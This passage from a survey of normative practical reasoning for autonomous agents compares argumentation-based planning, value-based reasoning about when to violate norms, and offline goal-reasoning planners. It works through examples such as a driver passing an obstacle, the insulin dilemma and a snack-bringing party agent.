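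The effect isn't always an improvement. In an earlier version, Shams, De Vos and colleagues, in *Normative Practical Reasoning via Argumentation and Dialogue*, return to the employee who has to attend a meeting if the company pays for a test. The goals are now to go on strike, submit a report and earn the certificate. Taking the test also creates a duty to attend an interview, which the employee ranks above the meeting. The four plans are:

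| Plan | Goals achieved | Violations | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report | None | No |
| 2 | Report and certificate | Misses the meeting | Yes |
| 3 | Report and certificate | Misses the meeting, goes to the office while on leave | Yes |
| 4 | Strike and certificate | Misses the meeting | Yes |

Plan 1 violates no obligations, but the method rejects it because it misses the certificate and nothing in the plan conflicts with that goal. Plan 2 misses the meeting but is justified because the meeting clashes with the interview. The employee has a duty to attend the interview only after choosing to take the test, so the plan itself creates the conflict that justifies the violation. Even if the employee cared far more about the meeting than about the certificate, the result would be the same, because the two don't directly conflict under the definitions and a preference between them therefore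 has no effect. If the method instead weighed penalties for violations against the value of goals, it would choose plan 1 whenever the penalty for missing the meeting exceeded the value of the certificate.

The 2019 paper also gives a result for two justified plans whose accepted arguments differ in only one place, apart from the arguments for the plans themselves. The plan with the preferred argument is better, unless that argument is for a norm and the other is for a goal. Shams and colleagues concede that this exception "is not intuitive" and attribute it to the priority of goals.

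In the water example, one plan tests the water, finds contamination and shuts off the supply, so the hospital can't run. Another plan skips the test and runs the hospital. Even an agent that ranks the duty to shut off contaminated water above the hospital will choose the second plan, because neither plan violates anything and only the second runs the hospital. Putting norms first, which the paper allows, doesn't change this. To get the agent to test, the designer would also have to reward compliance instead of only counting violations. The paper mentions this variant, but it would give the agent a reason to look for duties to trigger.

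### Explaining a violation in a dialogue

The argumentation framework is more clearly useful for explaining a choice. Shams and colleagues use a game called Socratic discussion, which Martin Caminada and others developed. One player defends the plan, and the other challenges it with arguments that attack something the defender has said. The defender must answer each challenge with an argument that attacks it. The challenger can't repeat a challenge, and wins if the defender runs out of answers or has to rely on an argument the challenger has already used. The defender wins if the challenger runs out of challenges first. The defender has a winning strategy for every justified plan.

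In the discussion of Plan 4, the challenger asks why the plan doesn't include submitting the report. The defender answers that the plan achieves the goal of striking, which conflicts with submitting the report. The challenger then asks why the plan violates the duty to attend the meeting, and the defender replies that it complies with the duty to attend the interview, which conflicts with the meeting. Each answer names a particular goal or norm, which is more helpful than comparing two totals.

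The answers leave out the preferences, however. A still earlier version, *Argumentation-based Normative Practical Reasoning* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues), put all plans into one framework and used the grounded extension. Its employee could either strike or attend the meeting. Whichever action ranked higher was in the best plan, and the dialogue gave it as the reason for not doing the other. A colleague who heard the dialogue would learn that the two conflict, but not why the employee chose one over the other. Shams and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because the program uses the preferences to turn attacks into defeats before the dialogue starts.

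A successful defence also doesn't show that the plan is the best one. The agent could defend plan 3 as successfully as plan 4, even though plan 3 has an extra violation and loses the comparison. Plans 2 and 4 tie for best, so if a user asks why the employee is striking instead of submitting the report, the agent could defend the opposite choice equally well. A full explanation would also have to compare the plan with the others. It's unclear how convincing people would find the dialogues, because Shams and colleagues left user tests to future work.

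### What the method takes as given

The planner has to produce the plans beforehand, and it can't stop at the best one, because a goal is feasible if any plan achieves it and the final comparison covers every justified plan. Using a separate framework for each plan keeps the frameworks small, but there may be very many of them.

Like the disaster planner, the method assumes that each action has a single outcome and that only actions activate norms. The 2019 paper proposes extending the method to norms that depend on states or on the violation of other norms.

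Some of the restrictions exist for the sake of the explanations. For example, the camp must be ready at exactly time 15, although it would be more natural to allow any time before a deadline. Shams and colleagues avoid such flexible goals because an agent might fail to achieve one for different reasons at different times, which could make it impossible to give a specific reason for the failure.

The agent receives its preferences from outside, and the framework has no arguments about whether they are good. If the agent ranks the hospital above the duty to stop contaminated water, the method justifies giving that water to patients, and the agent will win the dialogue about that decision.

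## Asking what a norm is for: value-based argument in a road-traffic case

In the earthquake scenario, the hospital is meant to make people well, and the duty to shut off contaminated water is meant to keep them from falling ill. Shams and colleagues' agent has only a ranking, with no information about either purpose. *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2017) proposes that an agent should reason about the social and moral values its norms serve, such as life, safety and justice. Such an agent would follow a norm as long as doing so serves those values, and otherwise look for the violation that serves them best.

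### Bollards and fines

Their example of a hard norm is a row of bollards that keeps vehicles out of a park. A designer can prove that no car will get in, but the proof covers only the situations in the designer's model. If someone has a heart attack in the park, the bollards also stop the ambulance. The rule was meant to protect park users, but in this case enforcing it endangers one of them.

The designer could instead leave the park open and fine drivers who enter. Some fines are compensation, like a library's charge for a late book, and work as prices, much as penalties do in the disaster planner. Others are deterrents, but Bench-Capon and Modgil point out in *When and How to Violate Norms* that sanctions also discourage people who ought to violate the norm, such as the ambulance driver. The authorities could waive the fine, but only if they agree that the violation was justified, and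 authorities often don't, as Gandhi and Mandela found. If drivers don't expect a fine, some will enter the park for no good reason.

Lawmakers can list exceptions, such as one for ambulances, but no list covers every case. Bench-Capon and Modgil therefore treat any departure from the main rule as a violation, even if the law makes an exception for it. This drops the distinction between exceptions and violations, which mattered in the example of the white fence by the cliff. It also means that passing a parked car, their main example, counts as a violation, though it is presumably legal almost everywhere.

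### Joint actions and values

Whether a driver can safely cross into the other lane depends on what the oncoming driver does, which a planning model with a single actor can't represent. Bench-Capon and Modgil use an action-based alternating transition system, a model that Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek introduced in 2005. (Oren's argument schemes use it too.) It consists of:

- a finite set Q of states, with an initial state q₀;
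- a set Ag of agents, where each agent i has its own set of actions Acᵢ;
- a function ρ, where ρ(α) is the set of states in which action α is possible;
- a function τ, where τ(q, j) is the state that results from joint action j in state q;
- a set Φ of atomic propositions, and a function π, where π(q) is the set of those that are true in q.

A joint action contains one action for each agent, whether or not the agents coordinate. The function τ serves the same purpose as γ in classical planning, except that no agent controls the result alone.

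Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007) add values to this model in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*. A function δ(q, q′, v) labels the transition from q to q′ with +, − or =, depending on whether the transition promotes, demotes or does not affect value v. For example, a transition demotes life if someone is alive in q and dead in q′.

The labels supply reasons for action through an argument scheme. In circumstances R, the agent should do A, because this leads to circumstances S, in which goal G holds, and so promotes value V. Formally, the agent should do its part of j in state q if τ(q, j) = q′, G is false in q and true in q′, and δ(q, q′, V) = +. A negative version covers actions that avoid demoting a value. Anyone can then challenge the argument with one of 17 critical questions, which belong to three stages of reasoning:

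| Stage | Number of questions | Example for a driver who wants to change lane |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | 8 | Would changing lane get the car past the obstacle? |
| Establishing the facts | 2 | Will the oncoming driver stop? |
| Choosing the action | 7 | Would changing lane demote some other value? |

Arguments about what to do are labelled with the values they appeal to, and the agent's ranking of these values determines which attacks count as defeats. Bench-Capon and Modgil call an ordering of values an "audience", because whether an argument persuades depends on who is listening. Two agents who rank values differently can therefore make different choices even if they agree on all the facts and arguments.

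### An obstacle in the road

British law requires drivers to keep left. This helps prevent collisions, so it serves progress and safety. But drivers often have to cross to the right to get around parked cars, roadworks or cyclists.

Bench-Capon and Modgil describe the situation with four digits. In state 2100, there is a stationary obstacle ahead (2), an oncoming car that can stop safely (1), a driver who can also stop safely (0), and no collision so far (0). Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which gives 25 joint actions. The values are each driver's progress and safety, and the safety of pedestrians.

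| First driver | Oncoming driver | Values demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Continues or slows down | Does anything | First driver's progress and safety |
| Stops | Does anything | First driver's progress |
| Changes lane | Continues or slows down | Both drivers' progress and safety |
| Changes lane | Stops | Oncoming driver's progress |
| Changes lane | Changes lane | Oncoming driver's progress and safety |
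| Changes lane | Mounts the pavement | Perhaps pedestrians' safety |
| Mounts the pavement | Does anything | Perhaps pedestrians' safety |

(Where the oncoming driver "does anything", their choice may also cause harm that the table leaves out.)

The first two rows cover every way of keeping left, and each demotes at least one of the values that the law should promote. That is a reason to consider violating it. Bench-Capon and Modgil don't write out the arguments one by one, but the scheme yields these:

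- Stop, because hitting the obstacle would demote the driver's safety.
- Don't stop, because waiting would demote the driver's progress.
- Change lane, because the driver can keep going if the oncoming driver stops.
- Don't change lane, because the oncoming driver may not stop, and a head-on collision would demote both drivers' safety.
- Mount the pavement, because this gets past the obstacle whatever the oncoming driver does.
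- Don't mount the pavement, because there may be pedestrians on it.

The warning about a head-on collision defeats the argument for changing lane unless the driver ranks their own progress above both drivers' safety. The warning about pedestrians works in the same way. The ordering therefore decides both whether the driver violates the law and how:

| Ordering, highest value first | With an oncoming car | With no oncoming car |
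|---|---|---|
| Everyone's safety, then progress | Stop | Change lane |
| Pedestrians' safety, own progress, drivers' safety | Change lane | Change lane |
| Own safety, own progress, pedestrians' safety | Mount the pavement | Change lane |

Bench-Capon and Modgil discuss the first two drivers and expect most people to be like the first. The third driver follows from the same outcomes. When there is no oncoming car, changing lane demotes no value, while stopping takes time and mounting the pavement may hurt someone. All three drivers then break the law by changing lane, so the ordering of their values matters only when there is an oncoming car.

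The four digits can also describe harder cases, such as state 2210, in which neither car can stop safely. If the oncoming driver continues, keeping left means hitting the obstacle, changing lane means hitting the other car, and mounting the pavement may mean hitting pedestrians. Changing lane was the best violation on an empty road, but here it is worse than keeping left because it also harms the other driver. The choice between keeping left and mounting the pavement depends on whether the driver's own safety ranks above that of pedestrians, so an ordering that treats everyone's safety alike doesn't settle it.

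The labels are also crude, since a dented bumper and a death both count as demoting safety. Bench-Capon and Modgil leave degrees of promotion and demotion to future work. Where an outcome is uncertain, they suggest arguing about what is likely (there may be few pedestrians late at night) or calculating expected values, which would again require the designer to put numbers on values.

### Who ranks the values?

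*When and How to Violate Norms* treats software agents as proxies for people, with the values of whoever they represent. A car would then order values as its owner does, even if the owner is impatient. But Bench-Capon and Modgil also require the agent's ordering of values to be acceptable to the society in which it acts, although they think that several orderings may be acceptable.

In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die unless he takes some from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. The values are life and freedom, and people lose their freedom when they run out of money. The morally correct ordering puts life above freedom and treats Hal and Carla alike. A self-interested Hal ranks his own life above Carla's, but her life above his freedom. A selfish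 Hal ranks even his freedom above her life. Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider an action impermissible if only the selfish ordering supports it. In the road case, this test rules out what the two drivers who rank their own progress above someone else's safety would do.

The test assumes that safety matters more than progress. In *Representing Norms with Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2019) concede that researchers have mostly chosen values ad hoc, and they give progress and safety as an example. To justify the choice better, they draw on Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which places food and shelter before safety, and safety before belonging, esteem and self-fulfilment. They also use John Rawls's idea that people should choose the rules of a society without knowing which position they will have in it. People who might turn out to be pedestrians would be unlikely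 to let drivers use the pavement to save time.

Bench-Capon and Modgil would also derive orderings of values from a society's court decisions and moral stories. They reject machine learning for this purpose because it finds rules that many cases support, whereas a single authoritative judgment can create an exception. They think that moral stories leave little doubt about the right choice, but their own two examples conflict. In Aesop's fable, which ranks justice above mercy, the ant works all summer while the grasshopper plays, and in winter the ant refuses to share its food and lets her starve. The parable of the Prodigal Son, in which a father welcomes back a son who has wasted his inheritance, puts mercy first. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest a compromise in which idlers get food the first time but not again.

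The values an action is labelled as promoting can matter as much as how those values are ordered. The ant's refusal seems heartless if it is labelled as promoting the ant's own pleasure while the grasshopper dies, but it can even seem virtuous if it is labelled as promoting justice, as Bench-Capon and Modgil note. An agent that chose its own labels could probably justify almost any violation. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, makes the designer responsible for the ethics and requires only that the agent behave acceptably, though the designer then has to get both the labels and the ordering right.

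### Can others still rely on the rule?

Every argument in the road example appeals to progress or safety, and none appeals to the law itself, so a driver with the same beliefs about other traffic would make the same choice without a law about keeping left. The law affects the choice only through what drivers expect of one another, but these expectations are much of the point of a traffic rule. The driver who changes lane in state 2100 assumes that the oncoming driver is less reckless and will stop. If the oncoming driver makes the same assumption and continues, they collide head-on.

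Bench-Capon and Modgil don't answer this objection directly, but some of their ideas bear on it. They agree with the philosopher R. M. Hare that people should usually apply familiar rules, think from first principles only about serious or novel problems, and keep the conclusion for similar cases. In *Representing Norms with Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, a norm therefore replaces the arguments that led to it. The norm attacks the argument for the forbidden action, and citizens have to accept the norm without debating its purpose again. An exception attacks this attack. The norm stays in force but no longer defeats the argument for the forbidden action, so the agent may choose whether to take that action.

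Their example is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, under which the police normally need a warrant for a search. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed the police to search a car without a warrant because the car could have left the area before they got one. Courts worked out the limits of this exception in later cases, for instance for a car parked on the suspect's driveway. People can rely on an exception that a court has announced, but they get no warning of one that an autonomous car invents a second before a collision.

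No list of exceptions is complete, so an agent must sometimes violate a norm when no listed exception applies. It then has to recognise that the case is unusual enough to justify reasoning from first principles. Bench-Capon and Modgil offer no test for this apart from value-based reasoning itself, and an agent that used such reasoning to check every case would be hard to predict.

A designer could treat reliability as a separate value. When Bench-Capon and Modgil discuss how a society's norms develop, they rank honesty just below life, because there will usually be some other reason to break an agreement. Drivers could have a similar value, and any violation that surprises others would demote it. This would discourage a car from changing lane in traffic but leave it free to do so on an empty road.

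In *Taking the Long View*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe a stronger way to protect a norm. An argument that an action is morally or legally unacceptable could undercut the reasons for taking it, and no ranking of values would then restore them. Driving on the pavement is an obvious candidate for such an objection. This protection would be less absolute than a bollard, because another argument could still defeat the objection, but they doubt whether it is ever desirable to have a rule that preferences cannot override.

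Drivers would also be easier to predict if they all used the same ordering. Bench-Capon and Modgil are reluctant to require this because it would impose the designer's morality on everyone, and because different orderings may lead agents to take on different social roles, though the latter seems a weak reason for variety on the road.

### Looking beyond the next state

The road example considers only one joint action, so stopping in state 2100 counts only as lost progress. But the oncoming car may have passed by the next step, and the driver could then change lane safely. *Taking the Long View* adds reasons to the scheme for cases like this, where an action enables the agent to promote a value on the next move or risks demoting one. In its example, a chess player can force a draw immediately or play a safe move that keeps the draw available. The safe move seems to waste time, but it gives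 the opponent a chance to make a mistake and lose. The 2017 paper also lists these reasons, but doesn't apply them to the road example.

In the insulin case, the second step can change the answer. Taking the insulin does Carla no immediate harm, since she dies only later if nobody replaces it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore include arguments for two-step strategies, such as taking the insulin and then compensating Carla. With the morally correct ordering, what Hal should do depends on who has money:

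| Who has money | Take the insulin? | Compensate Carla? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | Impossible |
| Only Carla | Yes | Impossible |
| Only Hal | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Either is acceptable |

Hal doesn't know whether Carla has money. If he has money himself, he should take the insulin and compensate her, which is acceptable whether or not she has any. If he has none, Atkinson and Bench-Capon call taking the insulin excusable but not morally correct, because Carla may be unable to replace it. They never mention in their arguments that taking the insulin is theft. They also base the reason to compensate Carla on her life and freedom, not on a rule about making up for a violation.

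A planner could look for longer strategies. For example, the driver could stop, wait for a gap, pass the obstacle and move back to the left, or turn round and take another road. The planner could then compare how long each plan violates the law and which values it demotes. However, the number of possibilities grows quickly because the other driver also acts. If all the actions stay available, 25 joint actions at the first step become 625 sequences of two and 15,625 sequences of three.

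A planner would also help with some unforeseen situations. Bench-Capon and Modgil object to bollards because the designer's model may leave out the heart attack, but a value-based agent needs a model too. Bench-Capon acknowledges that reasoning about consequences depends on a complete and reliable transition diagram. If the grasshopper has a gun, an ant that still reasons from the old diagram will refuse to give her food and get shot. A planner generates transitions from descriptions of actions, so it can handle new combinations of familiar facts, such as an ambulance, a patient and a park with a second entrance, but it can't account for a gun that is missing from those descriptions.

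## Foreseeing obligations that a plan will trigger: offline goal reasoning

In the road example, the law about keeping left applies before the driver does anything. But an agent's own actions can bring a norm into force, and the agent may have to prepare for that norm before it applies. Pardo and Straßer (2024) conclude in *The Goal after Tomorrow* that such an agent has to choose its goals and actions together.

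Their example is a party. The agent wants to meet a friend there, people ought to bring snacks to parties, and by the time the agent arrives, every snack shop will be closed. Pardo and Straßer write desires and norms in the same form, as a rule (p, q), which makes q a goal if p is true. The agent violates the rule if p is true and q is not. Here the rules are (⊤, meet) and (party, snacks), and there are two actions:

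| Action | Precondition | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | Not at the party | At the party, has met the friend |
| Buy snacks | Not at the party | Has snacks |

Before it sets off, the agent's only goal is to meet the friend. The snacks norm doesn't apply yet because the agent isn't at the party. Deontic detachment doesn't help either, because being at the party is only a side effect of meeting the friend and not itself a goal. (If the agent's desire were to be at the party, deontic detachment would make snacks a goal straight away.)

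The agent can go directly to the party or buy snacks first. Both plans achieve the goal, so a planner may return either. Pardo and Straßer look at what happens if it returns the direct one.

### Finding out too late

The outcome depends on when the agent reconsiders its goals:

| Cycle | When the agent reconsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Never | It arrives without snacks and stops |
| BDI | After carrying out a plan | It arrives, acquires the goal of having snacks, and finds no plan |
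| Online goal reasoning | After each action, or the first few | The same as BDI |
| Offline goal reasoning | After simulating a plan, before carrying it out | It discovers the problem at home and looks for another plan |

In the first three cycles, the agent violates a norm it could easily have followed. Splitting the journey into smaller steps wouldn't help the online agent, because only the last step puts it at the party.

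Online goal reasoning is better suited to events that nobody could have predicted. In *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026) simulate a boat that rescues tsunami survivors, whom waves can knock overboard again. If the boat reaches its base with fewer people than expected, it adopts the goal of going back to look for them. The boat could not have predicted whom the waves would wash away, whereas the party agent's model already includes the closed shops.

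Some recent agents would make the party agent's mistake. Those in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) plan without weighing the burden of obligations that may arise later, and address an obligation only when its condition becomes true. In other designs, norms don't create goals at all, so an agent would never buy snacks because of the norm. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026), for example, uses norms only as "guard rails". If a user tells that paper's agent that it must share her health conditions with her children, the agent may do so as part of a plan, but the obligation won't lead it to make such a plan.

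Planners that check norms along every candidate plan, such as Panagiotidi's, could find the plan with the snacks. But they start from a fixed list of goals, while in offline goal reasoning, goals also come from the norms.

### Goals as a function of the state

An offline agent uses three functions:

- The update function γ(s, π) gives the state that results from carrying out plan π in state s. This is the γ of classical planning, applied to a whole plan.
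- The goal function β(s) gives the goals that the agent has in state s, after resolving any conflicts between them.
- The planning function φ(s, g) gives a plan that leads from s to a state in which every goal in g is true.

The goal function is memoryless, so it depends only on the current state and not on the agent's earlier goals. A designer can write it by hand, compute it from an ethical theory, or derive it from norms with a deontic logic. Pardo and Straßer mostly derive it from norms by factual detachment. In the party example, β(s) is {meet} in every state where the agent is away from the party and {meet, snacks} in every state where it is at the party.

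A solution is a plan π that ends in a state whose own goals are all true:

γ(s₀, π) ⊨ β(γ(s₀, π))

Such a state is called a fixed point of the goal function, and an agent that reaches it has nothing left to do. Buying snacks before going to the party is a solution. Going directly isn't, because the agent would then have an unmet goal of having snacks. Pardo and Straßer prove that if β uses only factual detachment, the solution states are exactly those in which the agent violates none of its rules.

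### Six planners

They define six planners, which differ mainly in what they do when a simulated plan leads to a new goal:

| Planner | Method | Response to a new, unmet goal |
|---|---|---|
| βClassical | Plans for the initial goals | Returns the plan anyway |
| UniClass | Plans for the initial goals, then checks the final state | Reports failure |
| Append | Plans for the initial goals, then checks the final state | Extends the plan to reach the new goals |
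| Replan | Plans for the initial goals, then checks the final state | Discards the plan and makes another from the initial state to the new goals |
| Universal | Adds one action at a time until it reaches a solution state | Keeps adding actions |
| βSaturate | Imagines its current goals coming true, works out the resulting goals, and repeats this until it reaches a solution state | Plans only once, for the solution state it has imagined |

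If the first plan is to go directly to the party, βClassical returns it. UniClass reports failure, and so does Append, because the agent can't buy snacks once it is at the party. Replan starts again from home with both goals and returns a plan to buy the snacks first.

The planners make arbitrary choices, so one that fails in this way may still succeed with different choices. A planner counts as complete for a problem if, whenever a solution exists, some series of choices leads to one. A working program would have to go back and try other choices. UniClass and Append would then also find the plan that buys snacks first, since that plan achieves the initial goal too.

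An asterisk in the names of the paper's first four planners means that the planning function inside them may continue past the first state that satisfies its goals. This helps when the only solution lies beyond that state.

Pardo and Straßer also describe every planner as a repeated revision that starts from the empty plan and stops when the plan no longer changes. If s is the state that the current plan π leads to, the revisions for two of the planners are:

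- Append: replace π with π followed by φ(s, β(s))
- Replan: replace π with φ(s₀, β(s))

They prove that for each planner the repeated revision gives the same results as an explicit search program. Append stops at a solution because the goals at s are already true, so φ returns the empty plan and there is nothing to add. But the process may go on forever. If each of two states makes the other a goal, Append and Replan can alternate between them, so a practical version records the states it has visited and reports failure if it returns to one.

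### Which planner solves which problems?

The planners form a hierarchy according to the problems for which they are complete:

βClassical = UniClass ⊂ Append ⊂ Replan ⊂ Universal

βClassical belongs at the bottom with UniClass, although it can also return plans that aren't solutions. Universal is complete for every problem. βSaturate solves some problems that Replan can't solve, but fails on some that even UniClass can.

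A cooking example shows how UniClass and Append differ. A hungry agent ought to cook, after cooking it ought to clean up, and after cleaning up it ought not to cook for a while. In the model, cleaning up makes "cook" false again. UniClass requires a solution state in which its initial goal, "cook", is still true, and the agent can't reach one. Append plans to cook, simulates the plan, finds that this triggers the goal of cleaning up, and adds cleaning to the plan.

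A variation on the party example shows how Append and Replan differ. The agent now dislikes having snacks until it gets to the party, where it realises they would have been a nice gesture. Its initial goals are to meet the friend and have no snacks, and it can achieve both only by going directly to the party. Append therefore always starts with this plan and gets stuck at the party. Replan returns to the initial state with the goals it discovered at the party, and buys snacks on the way.

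(By the printed definitions, Replan fails on the cooking example, so the hierarchy needs a small correction. The planning function returns the empty plan whenever the initial state already satisfies its goals. The kitchen is clean at the start, so when Replan looks for a plan that ends with a clean kitchen, it gets the empty plan and is back where it began. Letting the function continue past the initial state would fix this.)

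In another variation, the shops are already closed. At home the agent feels it must bring snacks, but everyone at the party, including the agent once it arrives, thinks there should be none. Replan fails because it can't find a plan for its initial goals. Universal ignores those goals and goes to the party, where they no longer apply. βSaturate also finds this plan if the model treats meeting the friend as being at the party.

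βSaturate can fail on very simple problems, though. Take an agent that has one egg and wants an omelette whenever it has an egg. βSaturate imagines a state with both the omelette and the egg, which is out of reach because cooking uses up the egg. All the other planners cook the omelette. Pardo and Straßer describe a variant of βSaturate that solves this problem by planning only for the facts that differ from the initial state.

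### Solving more problems or pursuing the right goals

Universal is complete for every problem, but it can accept a plan that removes a goal instead of achieving it. In an example about akrasia, or weakness of will, an agent wants to work when it isn't browsing the internet and wants not to work when it is. It is currently doing neither. Working would achieve its current goal, but browsing would remove that goal and leave the agent equally satisfied, so browsing is also a solution. Universal may return either plan, while the other five return the plan to work. If working were a duty instead of a desire, Universal might let the agent escape it by making the duty's condition false.

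Append and Replan avoid this because they plan for the agent's current goals, but they therefore miss solutions that don't pass through those goals. Pardo and Straßer describe this as a trade-off between optimality and completeness, and tentatively favour Append and Replan. They also suggest combining planners. An agent that can use either Append or βSaturate solves all six of their main examples, although neither planner does so alone.

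The more capable planners generally need more computation. In the worst case, the number of rounds of computing goals, planning and checking the result grows linearly with the length of the solution for Append and quadratically for Replan. The paper compares the planners only through proofs and small examples, so it's unclear how they would perform on realistic problems.

### Conflicts and violations that the agent can't avoid

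The goal function has to resolve conflicts between norms. If it uses a logic with priorities, an outranked norm produces no goal, so a solution may violate that norm. The planners return the first solution they find, without counting such violations or comparing solutions.

Pardo and Straßer apply this to Corporal O'Reilly's orders, adding actions for the window and the heating. Suppose the heating is off and the window is closed. Greedy, the procedure that repeatedly applies the highest-ranking order in force, gives the goals of having the heating on and the window closed. The planner simulates turning on the heating, which brings the Colonel's order into force. That order outranks the Major's, so the new goals are to have the heating on and the window open.

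The corporal ends up in the state that Reduction recommends. Pardo and Straßer consider this remarkable because Greedy takes little computation, while Reduction is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method for it. But leaving the heating off would have been better, because it would have violated only the Captain's order. The corporal instead violates the Major's, which ranks higher. The planner foresees that turning on the heating will bring the Colonel's order into force, but doesn't treat that as a reason to leave the heating off.

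Optimization also depends on the starting point. In the original puzzle, it gave up only the Captain's order. If the heating is off and the window is closed, its only goal is already met. If the heating is on, its goals are to leave the heating on and open the window. The procedure treats the heating as a given, although the corporal could turn it off.

Conflicts that arise from the available actions are even harder for this method to handle. The hospital robot's designer could write its goals as lasting facts: the robot has delivered the dose, has never used the corridor during the rest hour, and has never carried drugs through the kitchen. These goals are logically consistent, so the three procedures keep all of them, however the designer ranks the norms. But the robot can't reach any state that satisfies them all, so every planner reports failure.

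If the designer instead writes the two prohibitions as norms about the robot's current location, both routes count as solutions, because the definition of a solution covers only the final state, in which the robot is on the ward and out of both forbidden places. Either way, the agent doesn't choose which obligation to violate. Pardo and Straßer point to oversubscription planning as a way to handle practical conflicts, but their planners don't include it. In oversubscription planning, an agent that can't achieve all its goals selects the best subset.

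A planner that penalized violations at every step would at least detect a trip through the corridor. Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, do this for a warehouse robot that patrols a room and ought not to enter squares where people are standing. They either forbid such moves or add a penalty for each one. In an easy layout, the robot goes around people if the penalty is above 4, but in a layout that requires a longer detour, the penalty has to be above 8.

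### What simulation does for detachment

Looking ahead can partly replace deontic detachment. In Chisholm's puzzle, the two kinds of detachment led to conflicting conclusions about whether Jones should tell his neighbours he is coming to help.

Pardo and Straßer use only factual detachment. They add a desire not to help, and let Jones tell his neighbours only before he helps them. If his duty to help outranks this desire, his initial goals are to help and, since he isn't helping yet, not to tell. When Replan simulates helping, the goal of telling appears, but by then it is too late to tell them. Replan therefore plans again from the start, this time to tell the neighbours and then help them. If the desire outranks the duty, Jones stays at home and tells nobody.

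Both results match most people's intuitions. The duty to tell now follows from the simulated fact that Jones helps, rather than from the duty to help. This avoids the unwanted duties that unrestricted deontic detachment can produce. But it relies on Replan or βSaturate, because Append would plan to help and then be unable to add the telling.

Pardo and Straßer suggest that tests of this kind could help settle which detachment principles suit law, ethics and desires, and whether a chain of norms should have the priority of its last norm or its weakest. They don't defend any one deontic logic.

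### Could an ordinary planner do the same?

A planning researcher might object that none of this needs a new kind of planner. For the party example, a reviewer of the paper suggested adding a fact called "final" as the only goal, along with actions that end the plan. These actions make "final" true only if the agent has met the friend and either isn't at the party or has snacks. An ordinary planner then has to produce a plan in which the agent buys the snacks first.

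Pardo and Straßer generalise this into two translations. One finds only solutions that UniClass could also find, and the other finds the same solutions as Universal. They give three reasons why this doesn't make offline goal reasoning redundant:

- The translations don't reproduce Append or Replan, and a translation that did might need an impractical number of extra facts and actions.
- The translations work only for factual detachment, and logics that resolve intricate conflicts seem unlikely to fit.
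- The translations use actions whose effects depend on the circumstances, which are costly to convert into classical planning.

The translations are also large because they contain one ending action for every combination of ways to comply with the rules. For 20 rules, the second translation needs 2²⁰ ending actions, or more than a million.

But a designer can avoid most of this growth by checking the rules one at a time. Each simple rule (p, q) gets two checking actions, one that is possible only if p is false and one that is possible only if q is true. The goal is for every rule to pass its check. With 20 rules, this takes 40 checking actions and one action that ends the main part of the plan. None of these actions has effects that depend on the circumstances.

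Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, use this technique for optional goals. An agent can collect a goal it has achieved without penalty, or forgo the goal and accept a penalty. On 110 problems with optional goals, an ordinary planner working on the translated problems found the best plan in nearly nine out of ten, while the best planner designed for optional goals did so in fewer than a third.

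The same idea would let an agent choose which rules to violate. For each rule, the designer adds a third checking action that passes whether or not the rule is met, with a cost equal to the penalty for violating it. A planner that minimises cost then picks the set of violations with the lowest total penalty. This would solve the hospital robot's problem if the designer writes the prohibitions as lasting facts, although someone still has to set the penalties.

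The objection about other deontic logics is also weaker than it looks. Pardo and Straßer prove that factual detachment can reproduce any memoryless goal function by using one rule per state to list that state's goals. In principle, a designer can therefore translate any such function into an ordinary planning problem. However, 30 facts give about a billion states, each with its own rule, whereas a prioritised logic might need only a few norms.

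Pardo and Straßer's case is strongest for the order in which Append and Replan pursue goals. The compact translation accepts any solution, as Universal does, so it could return the plan to browse the internet. But they show only that two particular translations have limits. They don't prove that a compact translation of Append or Replan is impossible, or that offline goal reasoning can't be reduced to planning.

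An agent can also plan for goals about the whole history of a plan, such as never having been at a party without snacks. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022) translates such goals into standard planning problems with only polynomial growth in size. The hospital could use such a goal to rule out the corridor at every step. Pardo and Straßer accept that planning with temporal goals solves the party example, but note that nobody has worked out how to derive these goals from norms.

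Researchers also dispute whether temporal logic can express norms properly. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) presents a paradox involving obligations, permissions and contrary-to-duty obligations as a reason to doubt that it can. In *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, Alechina and Dastani (2016) reply that the paradox rules out only one translation, in which "obligatory" means "always true" and "permitted" means "eventually true".

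### What the model leaves out

The model keeps the assumptions of classical planning, so the agent never has to weigh conflicting beliefs. If the shops were only likely to be closed, the model couldn't represent the risk of going directly. Its rules create goals but not permissions, and they don't cover norms that define legal categories, such as what counts as a vehicle.

The lack of memory is a more serious restriction for an agent with obligations. An agent that has promised to attend the party has the same goals as one that hasn't, unless the designer records the promise as a fact in the state. The agent also can't stick to an earlier goal when a later one conflicts with it. Pardo and Straßer suggest that goals with memory might need a policy such as preferring the earlier goal, and point out that most deontic logics don't cover goals acquired at different times.

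Some problems have no solution state. If the agent in the cooking example became hungry again after every meal, its goals would cycle between cooking and cleaning. The planners would report failure or never stop, although many people live by such a routine. Pardo and Straßer propose that future planners return repeating plans in these cases and try to minimise the violations in each cycle.

They also want agents to switch between offline and online reasoning, because simulation can't predict every violation and an online agent may notice one too late to prevent it. They leave open how an agent should decide when to switch.

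## Obligations that arise from violations: ranked programs and severity levels

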